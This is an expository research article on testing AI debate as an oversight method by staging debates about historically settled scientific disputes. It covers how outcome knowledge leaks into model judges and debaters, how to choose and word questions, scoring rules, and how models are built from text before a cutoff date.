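# Restricting language-model debaters and judges to the evidence available at a historical date

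## Why a debate about a settled question needs participants who do not know the answer

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, human or model, decides between them. Researchers propose it as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot check themselves, but it may not lead the judge to the truth. One possible test is to stage a debate about a historical dispute that has since been settled, such as whether continents move or what causes stomach ulcers, and see whether the judge picks the side that turned out to be right.

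The test fails if the judge or the debaters already know how the dispute ended. Experimenters therefore pick a historical cutoff date and try to keep later information from the participants. They can train a model only on text from before the date, use a model whose training ended before the dispute was settled, give a model only documents from the period, or instruct a present-day model to reason as a person of the time.

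### Debate, and the questions nobody can mark

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training pushes each debater to win as often as possible. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honesty should win, because a debater can win by exposing an opponent's falsehood. Irving and colleagues admit that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

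Their example is a holiday. Alice answers "Alaska", Bob answers "Bali", and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of considerations, only one line of attack and reply, but each side had every reason to look for the other's weakest point. In symbols, let $H(q, x, y)$ be the judge's verdict on a question $q$ after Alice's statement $x$ and Bob's reply $y$, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. Alice has a winning case when

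$$\exists x\, \forall y:\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

that is, when she can say something that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds a quantifier. With enough rounds and perfect play, a judge who can run only fast (polynomial-time) checks could decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a Go game of limited length. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy only.

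*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, says that once AI systems match or exceed people at many tasks, people may struggle to judge what the systems do, and a second strong system could point out the flaws. But debate is most needed where there is least to test it against. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work can be judged by a number that everybody can read, and normal science can be checked with experiments and proofs. In what he calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and they don't learn in time who was right. He includes philosophy and futurism in this category, along with part of the work on aligning AI systems with human intentions, such as identifying threats or assembling the overall case that a system is safe.

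*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the correct answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may not, and finds fuzzy tasks especially common in alignment research. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, built three benchmarks for reasoning on such tasks because many tasks in managing AI risk lack a practical feedback loop. Suppose that two models debate whether a philosophical argument is sound, and the judge finds for Alice. The experimenter has no known answer to check the verdict against, and the judge may report that the debate helped only because a debater was persuasive.

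### A substitute test, and how knowledge of the outcome spoils it

Carlsmith suggests testing debate in a domain where the experimenter knows the answer. One AI would argue for the true answer and another for a false one, and the experimenter would see which versions of debate lead an initially ignorant judge to the truth. Where the models themselves must not know the answer, he would hold it out of the training data or choose results that appeared after training ended. For futurism, he mentions the much more expensive option of separate training runs on data up to an earlier date.

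He also lists substitutes that need no history. Experimenters could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether a judge with AI help finds them, or build a simulated society and try to predict what happens in it. These tasks have clear answers but are invented for the experiment. A historical dispute contains errors that able people really made from incomplete evidence, which arguably makes it more like the questions debate is meant for. Later knowledge is still an imperfect answer key, since a judge can reason well from poor evidence and choose the side that turned out to be wrong. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), a study of human judges and detective stories, leaves to future work whether debate can support judgments about scientific explanations and new hypotheses.

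In the formula above, a judge that remembers the answer computes $H(q)$, which does not depend on the speeches $x$ and $y$. It returns the right verdict after a good debate, a bad one or none at all, so we can learn nothing about debate from its score.

Researchers using human judges have avoided this problem by choosing material the judges did not already know. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) staged debates about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. In 91% of the debates, the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%, so the judge's final belief came almost entirely from the debate. Michael and colleagues warn that the design is less reliable when the judge is a model, because the stories are in the public domain and may well have been in the model's training data.

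Choosing obscure topics does little to prevent a model from already knowing the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, picked ten scientific and technological developments that the general public is unlikely to know well, including mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, chose the right statement 84.85% of the time before reading any of the debate, so debate could have added at most about 15 percentage points. Its accuracy after the debate was 90.40%.

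The usual correction is to ask the judge the question without a debate and subtract that score from the score after the debate. The difference is called the debate gain. Subtraction accounts for what the judge already knew, but it cannot create room for improvement when the judge already scores near the maximum, and on a dispute that every schoolbook reports there may be no room at all. A gain of zero then looks like a failure of debate, when in fact the judge already knew the answer. Using human judges does not solve this problem for famous disputes, because most educated people know that continents move.

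Debaters who know the answer also cause a problem. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one line of reasoning throughout, because models tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position. A model that knows the answer to a settled question is under the same pull when it must defend the losing side.

### The channels of leakage

Leakage occurs when information from after the cutoff date reaches a debater or the judge. The information can come from a model's weights, the documents the model reads, the question, the instructions or the opponents' speeches.

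A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and they store what it has learned. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and converse, often from people's ratings of its answers. The knowledge cutoff is the date at which the training data ends, as reported by the developer or measured by someone. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, caution that developers publish this date to tell users when answers become unreliable, and do not offer it as a guarantee. The date may cover only pre-training, so ratings collected later may give the model a little information from after the cutoff.

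A great discovery is far harder to keep out of training data than a few stray months of later text. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) points out that the discovery, and the facts and technologies that depend on it, are scattered throughout the written record, so no general training set can exclude them. An experimenter who deleted every article on plate tectonics would still leave the earthquake maps and the geology exercises. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls knowledge stored in the weights "parametric leakage" and notes that cleaning the dataset does not remove it.

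Documents are the more obvious way for the answer to leak, since a model with a search tool can look up the outcome. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) observes that later content gets past date filters because the dates attached to web pages are unreliable. Even when every page is correctly dated, the search engine's ranking can reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, which they suspect was a result of the later pandemic.

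A question can reveal its own answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine somebody asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and an experimenter reusing the question in 2025. A forecaster who knows that the experimenter already has the answer can rule out "yes", because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, an experimenter who revives one minority theory out of hundreds of forgotten ones may well have chosen it because it later won. Wording can also reveal later events, since a reader in 1930 could infer from a question about "the interwar economy" that another war was coming.

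Instructions can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported system prompt (the text a developer places before every conversation) that told Anthropic's Claude who became US president in January 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff of November 2024. Instructing a 1930 judge not to mention plate tectonics has the same defect, since it names the winning theory.

Debate also lets the outcome leak in a way that lone forecasting does not. The judge is supposed to learn from the debaters, so a debater with modern knowledge can reveal the outcome by stating a fact, giving a date or just choosing suspiciously apt evidence.

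| Method | Weights | Documents | Question and instructions | Opponents' speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only on text from before the date | Closes, as far as the training text is clean | Leaves open if the model can search | Leaves open | Closes only if all debaters are such models and read nothing later |
| A model whose training ended before the answer came | Closes for that dispute, if the true cutoff is early enough | Leaves open if the model can search | Leaves open | Closes only if all debaters are such models and read nothing later |
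| Documents limited to the period | Leaves open | Closes, if the dates and the selection are sound | Leaves open | Narrows, if debaters may cite only those documents |
| Instruction to reason as of the date | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open, and adds text that may leak | Leaves open |

The experimenter has to choose and word the question with the cutoff date in mind, because no method in the table does this. Restricting training data also doesn't stop a search tool from returning later evidence, so a serious design has to combine methods. Unlike the other methods, instructing the model to disregard what it knows closes no channel, because the model still has the knowledge. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this simulated ignorance and concludes that it fails. The paper uses "true ignorance" for the state of a model that never saw the outcome.

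### Where the idea comes from

The proposal to train models only on text from before a chosen date grew out of an interest in forecasting and invention. In a short talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans described models trained on text up to 2019, 1900, or even 200 AD. A model with a 2019 cutoff could forecast the years to 2024, which financial modellers call backtesting. Evans was less interested in whether such a model would foresee the pandemic than in whether it could predict the next six months as evidence came in. A model with a 1989 cutoff could be asked to reinvent the web or quantum computing.

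Pre-training teaches a model to imitate text, whether or not the text is true, so anyone who wants a system that reasons well needs gold standards, meaning examples of good reasoning to train and test it on. In the talk, Evans names three sources of these: the judgment of living people, algorithms that can compute who won (as in a board game), and history. History is the only one of the three available for questions that living people cannot judge and no algorithm can answer.

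Evans also thought that some knowledge of the future would leak through even if every document were dated correctly. "There's a shadow of the future on past data", he said, because what people store depends on what they care about. A pamphlet from 1900 was more likely to be kept and scanned if its thesis later gained acceptance. A model trained on nothing written after 1900 could therefore still favour the views that later prevailed. Evans thought that leakage could be reduced enough to make the exercise worthwhile, but never to zero.

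Lukas Finnveden made a similar proposal in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on how AI might improve the way people form beliefs. Because forecasts that reach years ahead cannot be scored in time to be useful, he proposed training a capable model that has seen nothing from the last 3 years, or 30, or possibly 300, and using it as a "lab" for finding out which types of reasoning do well over long ranges, which he calls past-casting. An experimenter might learn from a shorter-range version, for instance, that arguments from analogy tend to work badly, and apply that lesson to questions that can't yet be answered. The case for debating settled disputes applies the same argument to philosophical questions instead of long-range forecasts.

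Finnveden wrote about forecasting and did not propose debates between models limited to past data. He asked for experiments on which arguments from AI systems lead people towards the truth and which mislead them, and he remarked that past-casting is difficult with human subjects. He also noted that mistaking a new text for an old one is the worse dating error, because it can expose a model to information from after the cutoff date, while the reverse mistake loses only a little training data.

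### What forecasting research supplies

Retrospective forecasting tests a forecaster on events that have already happened while withholding information from after a set date. A debate on a settled dispute has nearly the same structure, because in both cases the answer appears in text written after that date. One difference is that a forecast usually concerns something that had not yet happened by then, while a scientific dispute concerns something already true or false that nobody could yet show.

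Forecasting researchers usually score probabilities with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives probability $p$ to an outcome and $y$ is 1 when it occurs and 0 when it does not, the score is

$$B = (p - y)^2 .$$

Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who says 90% scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. Honesty pays under this rule. A forecaster who really believes the probability is $r$ but reports $p$ can expect a score of

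$$r(p-1)^2 + (1-r)p^2 = (p-r)^2 + r(1-r),$$

which is smallest when $p = r$. The same arithmetic works for the judge of a debate. A judge who moves from 60% to 80% on the correct answer improves from 0.16 to 0.04, a gain that a bare count of right and wrong verdicts would miss. A judge who starts at 98% has a score of 0.0004 and can gain practically nothing.

Most measurements of leakage come from forecasting research because forecasters could not avoid the problem. Waiting for real events takes months or years, so they test models on past ones. Li and colleagues note that the most capable models tend to have the latest knowledge cutoffs, which leaves the fewest past events that they have not already seen. Forecasters also have resolved questions with which to measure leakage. Li and colleagues put several hundred of these from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, to nine models. Because knowledge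 cutoffs differ, a question can fall after one model's cutoff and before another's, and comparing the two models' scores helps to separate leakage from the difficulty of the question. Debate researchers had less need to find out how much a model remembers because they could hide a story from the judge.

Their figures should be applied to historical scientific disputes with care. Forecasting questions mostly concern events of the last few years, about which a model has read a limited amount. Writers have retold the great scientific disputes for decades, in textbooks, obituaries and quiz books, and have nearly always included the outcome. If the leak is moderate for last year's election, it is probably larger for continental drift.

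## Choosing the disputes and scoring the verdicts

A judge that has never read about a dispute can sometimes infer the answer from the fact that someone is asking, which Paleka and colleagues call logical leakage. The question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday leaked its answer this way, because an experimenter in 2025 could not yet have marked "yes" as correct, so the answer had to be "no".

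They found the defect in at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another. They recommend keeping a question only if the experimenter could have confirmed the answer by now, whichever it was. For historical disputes, this rules out open-ended searches such as "Is there life on other planets?", which can enter a set of settled disputes only if the answer is yes.

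### Why famous disputes favour the outsider

A dispute can pass that test and still hint at its outcome, because people mostly retell disputes in which an outsider turned out to be right. Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* notes that films and novels are full of mavericks who triumph over hidebound colleagues, although total reversals in science are rare. An experimenter who lists famous disputes from memory will probably include many that the maverick won. A judge that detects it is being tested can then guess that the heterodox claim, meaning the one most experts of the time rejected, is right.

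Some invented numbers show how much this bet could be worth. Suppose that one heterodox claim in twenty is right, and that a vindicated claim is thirty times as likely as a refuted one to end up in the test. The chance that a heterodox claim in the test is right is then

$$\frac{1 \times 30}{1 \times 30 + 19 \times 1} \approx 0.61 .$$

A judge who knows nothing about the subject can move from 5% to 61% just by thinking about how the experimenter chose it.

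The test should pair vindicated heterodox claims with refuted ones, so that a judge who always backs the outsider gets half of the cases wrong. In 1903 Prosper-René Blondlot, a respected French physicist, announced a new radiation that he named N-rays, and about 120 scientists later claimed to have detected it. The American Physical Society's short history *September 1904* describes how the physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and secretly removed a prism from the apparatus, yet Blondlot went on seeing the same pattern. Polywater, a supposed new form of water that Soviet chemists reported in the 1960s, was also refuted.

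The vindicated and refuted claims also have to look alike. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions that other researchers had generated from news reports, and gave it no documents to read. It answered up to 80% of four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, so the wording was revealing answers. Adding altered questions with the opposite answer helped only partly, since many questions were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit. A refuted claim should therefore come from about the same field and decade as its vindicated partner, and have had similar support. If all the vindicated claims come from geology and all the refuted ones from fringe medicine, the judge can still guess the verdict from the field.

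Pairing doesn't stop a model from recalling outcomes. N-rays and polywater are standard cautionary tales, so a present-day model was very likely trained on accounts of how both ended. An even split of good and bad claims also doesn't match the setting being simulated, where most heterodox claims fail. A paired test can therefore show whether debate helps a judge tell good heterodox claims from bad ones, but not whether the judge is sceptical enough of heterodox claims in general.

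A more thorough remedy is to choose the disputes before looking up how they ended. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, proposes something similar for evaluating research questions written by AI systems. The system writes questions using documents up to a historical cutoff, and the experimenter freezes them before checking the later literature to see whether scientists answered each question, partly addressed it, posed it independently or ignored it. For debate, an experimenter could take every contested claim from one year's issues of a journal and then trace the outcomes, which would include forgotten failures. Many of the claims would turn out to have been ignored rather than settled, and dropping those would reintroduce some selection bias.

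### Wording the question in the period's terms

Polywater also shows that a dispute's name can reveal information from after the cutoff. According to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), the Soviet chemist Boris Deryagin called the liquid "modified water". A British group renamed it "anomalous water", and an American team introduced "polywater" in June 1969, after proposing that its molecules formed a polymer. A judge with a 1968 cutoff should therefore never see the word "polywater".

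The name "polywater" also favors one side of the dispute, because it was meant to suggest a polymeric structure, as Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973) explains. Rothenberg (1970), in *Anomalous water*, reported that critics were attacking the claim with linguistic techniques as well as experimental and theoretical ones. A neutral question would be whether the liquid that forms in very narrow glass and quartz tubes is a new form of water or ordinary water with something dissolved in it.

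The opposing answer has to come from the period too. Scientific American reports that when the French physician Alphonse Laveran blamed malaria on a protozoan (a single-celled organism that is not a bacterium), his fiercest critics were followers of Louis Pasteur. They already believed in germs but insisted that the cause was a bacterium. Someone writing the question today might set germs against bad air instead, which would make the judge's task too easy because supporters of bad air had largely left the argument.

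### The answer later accepted and the verdict the evidence justified

In June 1969 the journal *Science* published what looked like decisive evidence for polywater. Ellis Lippincott, a spectroscopist who had built one of the two best spectrometers in the United States, reported that the liquid's spectrum matched no known substance. His team found only traces of silicon and sodium in it. Sceptics had a good argument that if polywater were the most stable form of water, all water touching it should turn into it. But a judge who gave polywater a 60% chance of being real that July would have read the evidence sensibly and still favoured the wrong side.

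The evidence then changed quickly. According to Distillations, Lippincott said in April 1970 that impurities were a problem in his laboratory and that he had struggled to repeat his findings. In January 1971 Denis Rousseau of Bell Labs published a spectrum of his own sweat that matched that of an earlier polywater sample. A month later, a judge would have had little justification for staying at 60%, even though the true answer had not changed.

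Experimenters can mark a judge against the answer that scientists later accepted or against the justified verdict, which is the probability that a careful reader should have reached from the evidence available at the cutoff date. They can look up the accepted answer, but somebody has to estimate the justified verdict, and that person usually knows how the dispute ended. Mao concludes that researchers should measure how far human raters agree with one another before scoring any judge, human or model, against the raters' labels. The same check seems necessary here. If two historians of chemistry read the 1969 file separately and arrive at 30% and 70%, their estimates can't be used as a standard for marking a model.

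The later answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what was reasonable, which is a strong reason to keep scoring verdicts against it. But in any one case, this scoring may reward the wrong judge.

### Why one case is not enough

A theory can turn out to be true even though the evidence available at the cutoff date justified a probability of only 30%. A judge that assigns 30% then gets a Brier score of $(0.30 - 1)^2 = 0.49$, almost twice as bad as the 0.25 it would get for assigning 50% without reading anything. A judge that assigns 95% because it has leaked knowledge of the outcome scores $(0.95 - 1)^2 = 0.0025$, so we would pick that judge if we scored only this case.

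Suppose ten heterodox theories have equally weak evidence, and three turned out to be true. The table compares three judges. The honest judge assigns 30% to every theory. The gambler assigns 95% to every theory without any knowledge. The judge with a memory assigns 95% to the three true theories and 5% to the seven false ones. The last column gives the average squared distance from the justified 30%.

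| Judge | Score on one true theory | Average score on all ten | Average distance from the justified verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Gambler | 0.0025 | 0.6325 | 0.4225 |
| Remembers the outcome | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.1705 |

Scoring many cases exposes the gambler, whose average is three times as bad as the honest judge's. The judge with a memory still scores best by far, but over many cases its average can be implausibly good. When the evidence justifies a probability $r$, no honest judge can expect to score better than $r(1-r)$, which is 0.21 here. A judge that averages close to zero on a long list of poorly evidenced theories probably remembers how they turned out, unless the historians underrated the evidence.

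Using many cases also makes it possible to check calibration. A judge is calibrated if about 30% of the claims it assigns a 30% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Ten such claims are too few to establish this, because anywhere from one to five of them could easily be true even if the judge were perfectly calibrated. With a hundred claims, the usual range narrows to between about 21% and 39%.

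Calibration is not enough, because a judge that gives 50% on every question in an evenly paired test is perfectly calibrated even if it ignores the debates. In a papal election example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, while one who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, looks worse calibrated but is far more useful. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Forecasters do best on a proper score by reporting their honest probabilities, and plain accuracy is not a proper score.

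These scores require judges to state probabilities, which debate researchers already collect. Under the rules Michael and colleagues gave their AI debaters, the judge assigns a probability to each answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges recorded a verdict of true or false and a confidence from 0 to 100, before and after the debate. Such confidence ratings seem to provide some information about accuracy. When Carro and colleagues kept only the human judgments with a post-debate confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%.

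The cases should also be independent. Robert Koch found the microbes that cause anthrax, cholera and tuberculosis, and each discovery overturned an older view of the disease. If a test includes a dispute about each, a judge who decides that germs cause disease gets all three right on the strength of one belief. Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem in forecasting, where someone who bets everything on one party winning an election can get a whole set of political questions right by luck. If experimenters compare many judges and keep the best, they may choose the one that made the boldest bet. Drawing disputes from different fields and decades makes this less likely.

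There may be too few suitable disputes. Scientific American finds sudden reversals mainly in young disciplines that are just acquiring instruments able to test their first beliefs, and in subjects that have become political. Particle physics arguably had its last sudden reversal in 1957, after experiments showed that the weak nuclear force does not treat left and right alike. Some disputes never ended cleanly. S-matrix theory, which dominated particle physics in the 1950s and 1960s, lost ground to the quark model and then developed into string theory, so it is hard to say whether its supporters were simply wrong. An experimenter can use such a case only by asking about a narrower claim with a definite answer.

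### How memory dilutes the debate gain

Suppose that the judge remembers the outcome in a share $L$ of the cases and always answers those correctly, with or without a debate. In the other cases it is right with probability $a_0$ when it decides alone and $a_1$ after a debate. The experimenter observes

$$A_0 = L + (1-L)\,a_0, \qquad A_1 = L + (1-L)\,a_1 ,$$

so the observed debate gain is

$$A_1 - A_0 = (1-L)(a_1 - a_0).$$

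Suppose $L$ is 0.4 and debate raises true accuracy from 55% to 65%. The observed accuracy is then $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.55 = 73\%$ without debate and $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.65 = 79\%$ with it. Memory raises the judge's measured accuracy but reduces the measured gain from debate from 10 points to 6. If different cases go to the two conditions, the experimenter also needs roughly twice as many cases to distinguish the smaller gain from chance.

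The same arithmetic applies to an Anthropic experiment described in Quanta Magazine. Model judges answered questions about a science-fiction story correctly 54% of the time without a debate and 76% of the time with debaters trained to be persuasive. If the judges had also memorized 40% of the answers in training, those figures would have been about 72% and 86%, and the gain would have shrunk from 22 points to 13.

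If $L$ is known, dividing the observed gain by $1-L$ gives the true gain, provided the cases the judge does not remember are typical of the whole set. That is doubtful when models remember famous disputes and forget obscure ones. The correction also becomes useless as $L$ approaches 1. At $L = 0.9$, a true gain of 10 points appears as 1 point, and the correction multiplies any error in measuring it by ten.

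The formula also assumes that no argument can talk a knowing judge out of the right answer. Let $k$ be the share of remembered cases in which the debate does exactly that. The observed gain becomes

$$A_1 - A_0 = (1-L)(a_1 - a_0) - Lk .$$

In the example above, $k = 0.15$ is enough to reduce the observed gain to zero, and any higher value makes a helpful debate look harmful. Judges do lose right answers in this way. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, fell from 85.26% before the debates to 78.95% after them, though the drop could be chance ($p = 0.068$). The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is unlikely to be chance. Neither result shows whether the models had remembered the answers or worked them out, so $k$ remains unmeasured.

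Memory can also inflate the gain. A judge may fail to recall an outcome from the bare question and then recall it when a debater mentions a name or an experiment. Suppose it remembers 30% of the cases before the debate and 40% after, and the arguments don't help, so its accuracy on the rest stays at 55%. Observed accuracy still rises from 68.5% to 73%, and an experimenter would credit the debate for the 4.5-point gain.

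Models often remember something in between the full outcome and nothing. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat partial recall as a pull on the forecast. If $p$ is the honest probability and $y$ the outcome, the model states

$$p' = (1-w)\,p + w\,y ,$$

where $w$ runs from 0 (no recall) to 1 (complete recall). The error shrinks by a factor of $1-w$ and the Brier score by $(1-w)^2$, so the model saves a share $w(2-w)$ of its honest score. With $w = 0.5$ that share is already 75%. The judge whose honest answer was 30% would say 65% and score 0.1225 instead of 0.49. If recall pulls equally hard before and after the debate, the debate gain in Brier points also shrinks by $(1-w)^2$, so a judge that half remembers would show only a quarter of the real gain.

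Zhang and Stadie tested their rule by deliberately leaking outcomes into training data. They trained two copies of one model on the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. The two copies scored about the same on questions with no such documents, but with 64 documents per question, the copy trained on the outcomes had a better Brier score, by 0.063 on average, 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. Leakage therefore matters most where the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it well, as with a famous scientific reversal. However, the rule overstated the effect on the hardest questions. It also assumes that recall always moves a model's answer towards the truth, but a model that remembers the headlines about polywater better than the retraction would move towards the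 wrong answer.

Questions about invented material avoid the problem, because $L$ is zero by construction. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a forum post, describes 106 debate questions about three fictional continents that Claude Opus 4.6 made up. Running the same judge on invented and historical disputes could help show whether a small gain on the historical ones comes from memory or from weak debates, although the two kinds differ in other ways.

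### Why philosophical disputes are hard to include

Philosophy is one of the subjects where people most want debate to work, but it has very few settled disputes. When an old philosophical question gets a definite answer, it is often because somebody found a way to test it, which made it a scientific question. The idea of the aether, a substance supposed to fill all space, goes back to Aristotle, but whether it existed could be settled only when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley built an instrument sensitive enough to look for it in 1887. A debate about the aether with an 1886 cutoff would mostly test how a judge weighs physical evidence.

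Some questions, such as whether free will is compatible with determinism, have stayed in philosophy and have no later answer to look up. An experimenter could use the view that most philosophers now hold, but the majority can change without anyone having shown that the old view was wrong. The justified verdict is no easier to obtain, because the experts who would have to supply it disagree about what the arguments support. Philosophers do agree that some particular arguments contain a mistake, and a test could include those. But these cases are narrow, and a judge that can spot a known fallacy may still judge poorly when both sides reason carefully.

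## Models trained only on text from before the date

A model cannot reproduce the outcome of a dispute from its training if none of its training text reveals that outcome. The most thorough way to enforce a cutoff date is therefore to train a model from scratch only on text from before that date, which produces a period model. Later knowledge is hard to keep out because it can enter at every step, from the library catalogue to the final training in conversation.

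Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model they trained on English text up to the end of 1930, the largest period model they know of. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. A team of economic historians made Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoff dates. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three small models on Polish text, and Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained one on Classical Chinese. The table gives the models' sizes. A token is a word or part of a word.

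| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47, 107 and 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens | End of 1918 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.24 billion tokens | 1840 |

Levine and colleagues hoped to release in the summer of 2026 a model at the level of GPT-3 (2020). Their page still listed it as a plan in mid-September, and no larger talkie seems to have appeared since. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. SourcePulse's *history-llms*, a summary of the Ranke project, mentions collections of more than 600 billion tokens, but no larger Ranke model seems to have come out either.

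Levine and colleagues ended talkie's training text at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States. Copyright therefore limits which disputes a period model can judge, since the cutoff has to fall while the dispute is still open. talkie's training text ends three decades before polywater was first reported, so a debate about polywater would need a model trained on text up to 1969, much of which is still in copyright.

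### Gathering text with a reliable date

Builders usually start from a library catalogue and keep everything dated before the cutoff, but the catalogue date may not be the date the text was written. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM almost entirely on books digitized by Harvard Library, which they filtered by each item's main date. For a journal or an annual report, that can be the year the series began, so volumes published after the cutoff got through. TypewriterLM could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, five years after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced the answer to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that started in 1789.

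This fault matters a lot for scientific disputes, since scientists argue mostly in journals. Dropping every series from the training text removes much of the argument, but selecting series by their starting year may let in later volumes that reveal the outcome. The only good solution is to date each volume separately.

The open collections of old Chinese books have no publication dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This rule matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting collection mostly stopped at 1644, two centuries too early, but also contained twentieth-century material. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840, the model's most probable continuation was the name of the next reign, which began in 1851.

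For the second attempt, Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 9,643 books from their titles, catalogue categories, lengths and first 160 characters. Claude labelled 164 as later than 1840, 245 as modern critical editions and 825 as impossible to date, and Liu excluded all of these. Because Claude only supplied labels, it could not add modern facts to the training text, but a wrong label could still let in a late book.

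Translations cause a similar problem. One of Kocur's sources files each work under the literary period of the original, so a recent Polish translation of an old novel counts as old. After training, Kocur found 90 documents from this source that were certainly from after the cutoff, only 0.04% of the collection. The share was 0.38% even when Kocur counted every work whose author or translator lived past 1918. When a date is in doubt, the builder should assume the latest plausible one.

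### Turning scans into text

Everything in talkie's training text began as print, because nobody published digitally in 1930. Libraries convert scans to text with optical character recognition (OCR) software, and older OCR systems make many mistakes. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same works. For the same amount of computation, a model trained on raw OCR text reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on text that people had transcribed. Simple automatic clean-up raised this to about 70%.

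Newer OCR systems use a modern AI model to read the page and make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts. A model that cannot make out a smudged phrase will probably fill it in with whatever its training makes likely. The team is therefore developing its own OCR system for old print.

Cleaning the text can also remove evidence. Kocur's software drops a line of four or more words if fewer than 55% of them are alphabetic. This removes failed scans, but the dropped lines, many of them from tables and price lists, contained 52% of all the digits in the text. Luo and colleagues discard fragments with many symbols, which may have a similar effect. A model's training text might then include what each side in a scientific dispute claimed but few of the measurements they were arguing about.

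Kocur tried to correct twenty short passages by hand. In eleven of them, only 0.68% of the characters were wrong. The other nine could not be corrected, because the software had mixed lines from neighbouring columns or articles and nobody could work out the original text.

### Removing what later editors added

A copy of a book printed before the cutoff may include text added later. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, donors' names, web addresses and publishers' details, most of which reveal little about a scientific dispute. A later editor's introduction is a much greater risk because it often explains how the author's theory fared.

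Builders look for text added after the cutoff by searching for words that nobody used before it. Levine and colleagues used a classifier based on short sequences of words to discard suspicious documents, but it missed some. The output of an earlier talkie model with 7 billion parameters clearly reflected Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter model can reproduce some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany.

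A stricter word list also removes genuine period text. Kocur found "Stalin" as a surname in the press of 1914, a loan from 1908 that ran until 1968, and an encyclopedia in which the software had misread the year 1289 as 1989. He therefore excluded a document outright only for strong evidence, such as the word "Gestapo", and otherwise required several weaker signs. In total he removed 3,733 documents, including duplicates, or about 2.5% of the text.

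Word lists might also favour the losing side of a scientific dispute. The winners often coined the terms that later textbooks use, so a filter for modern scientific vocabulary could delete more of the winners' early papers than of the losers'. A builder should test the filter on the papers that started the dispute before relying on it.

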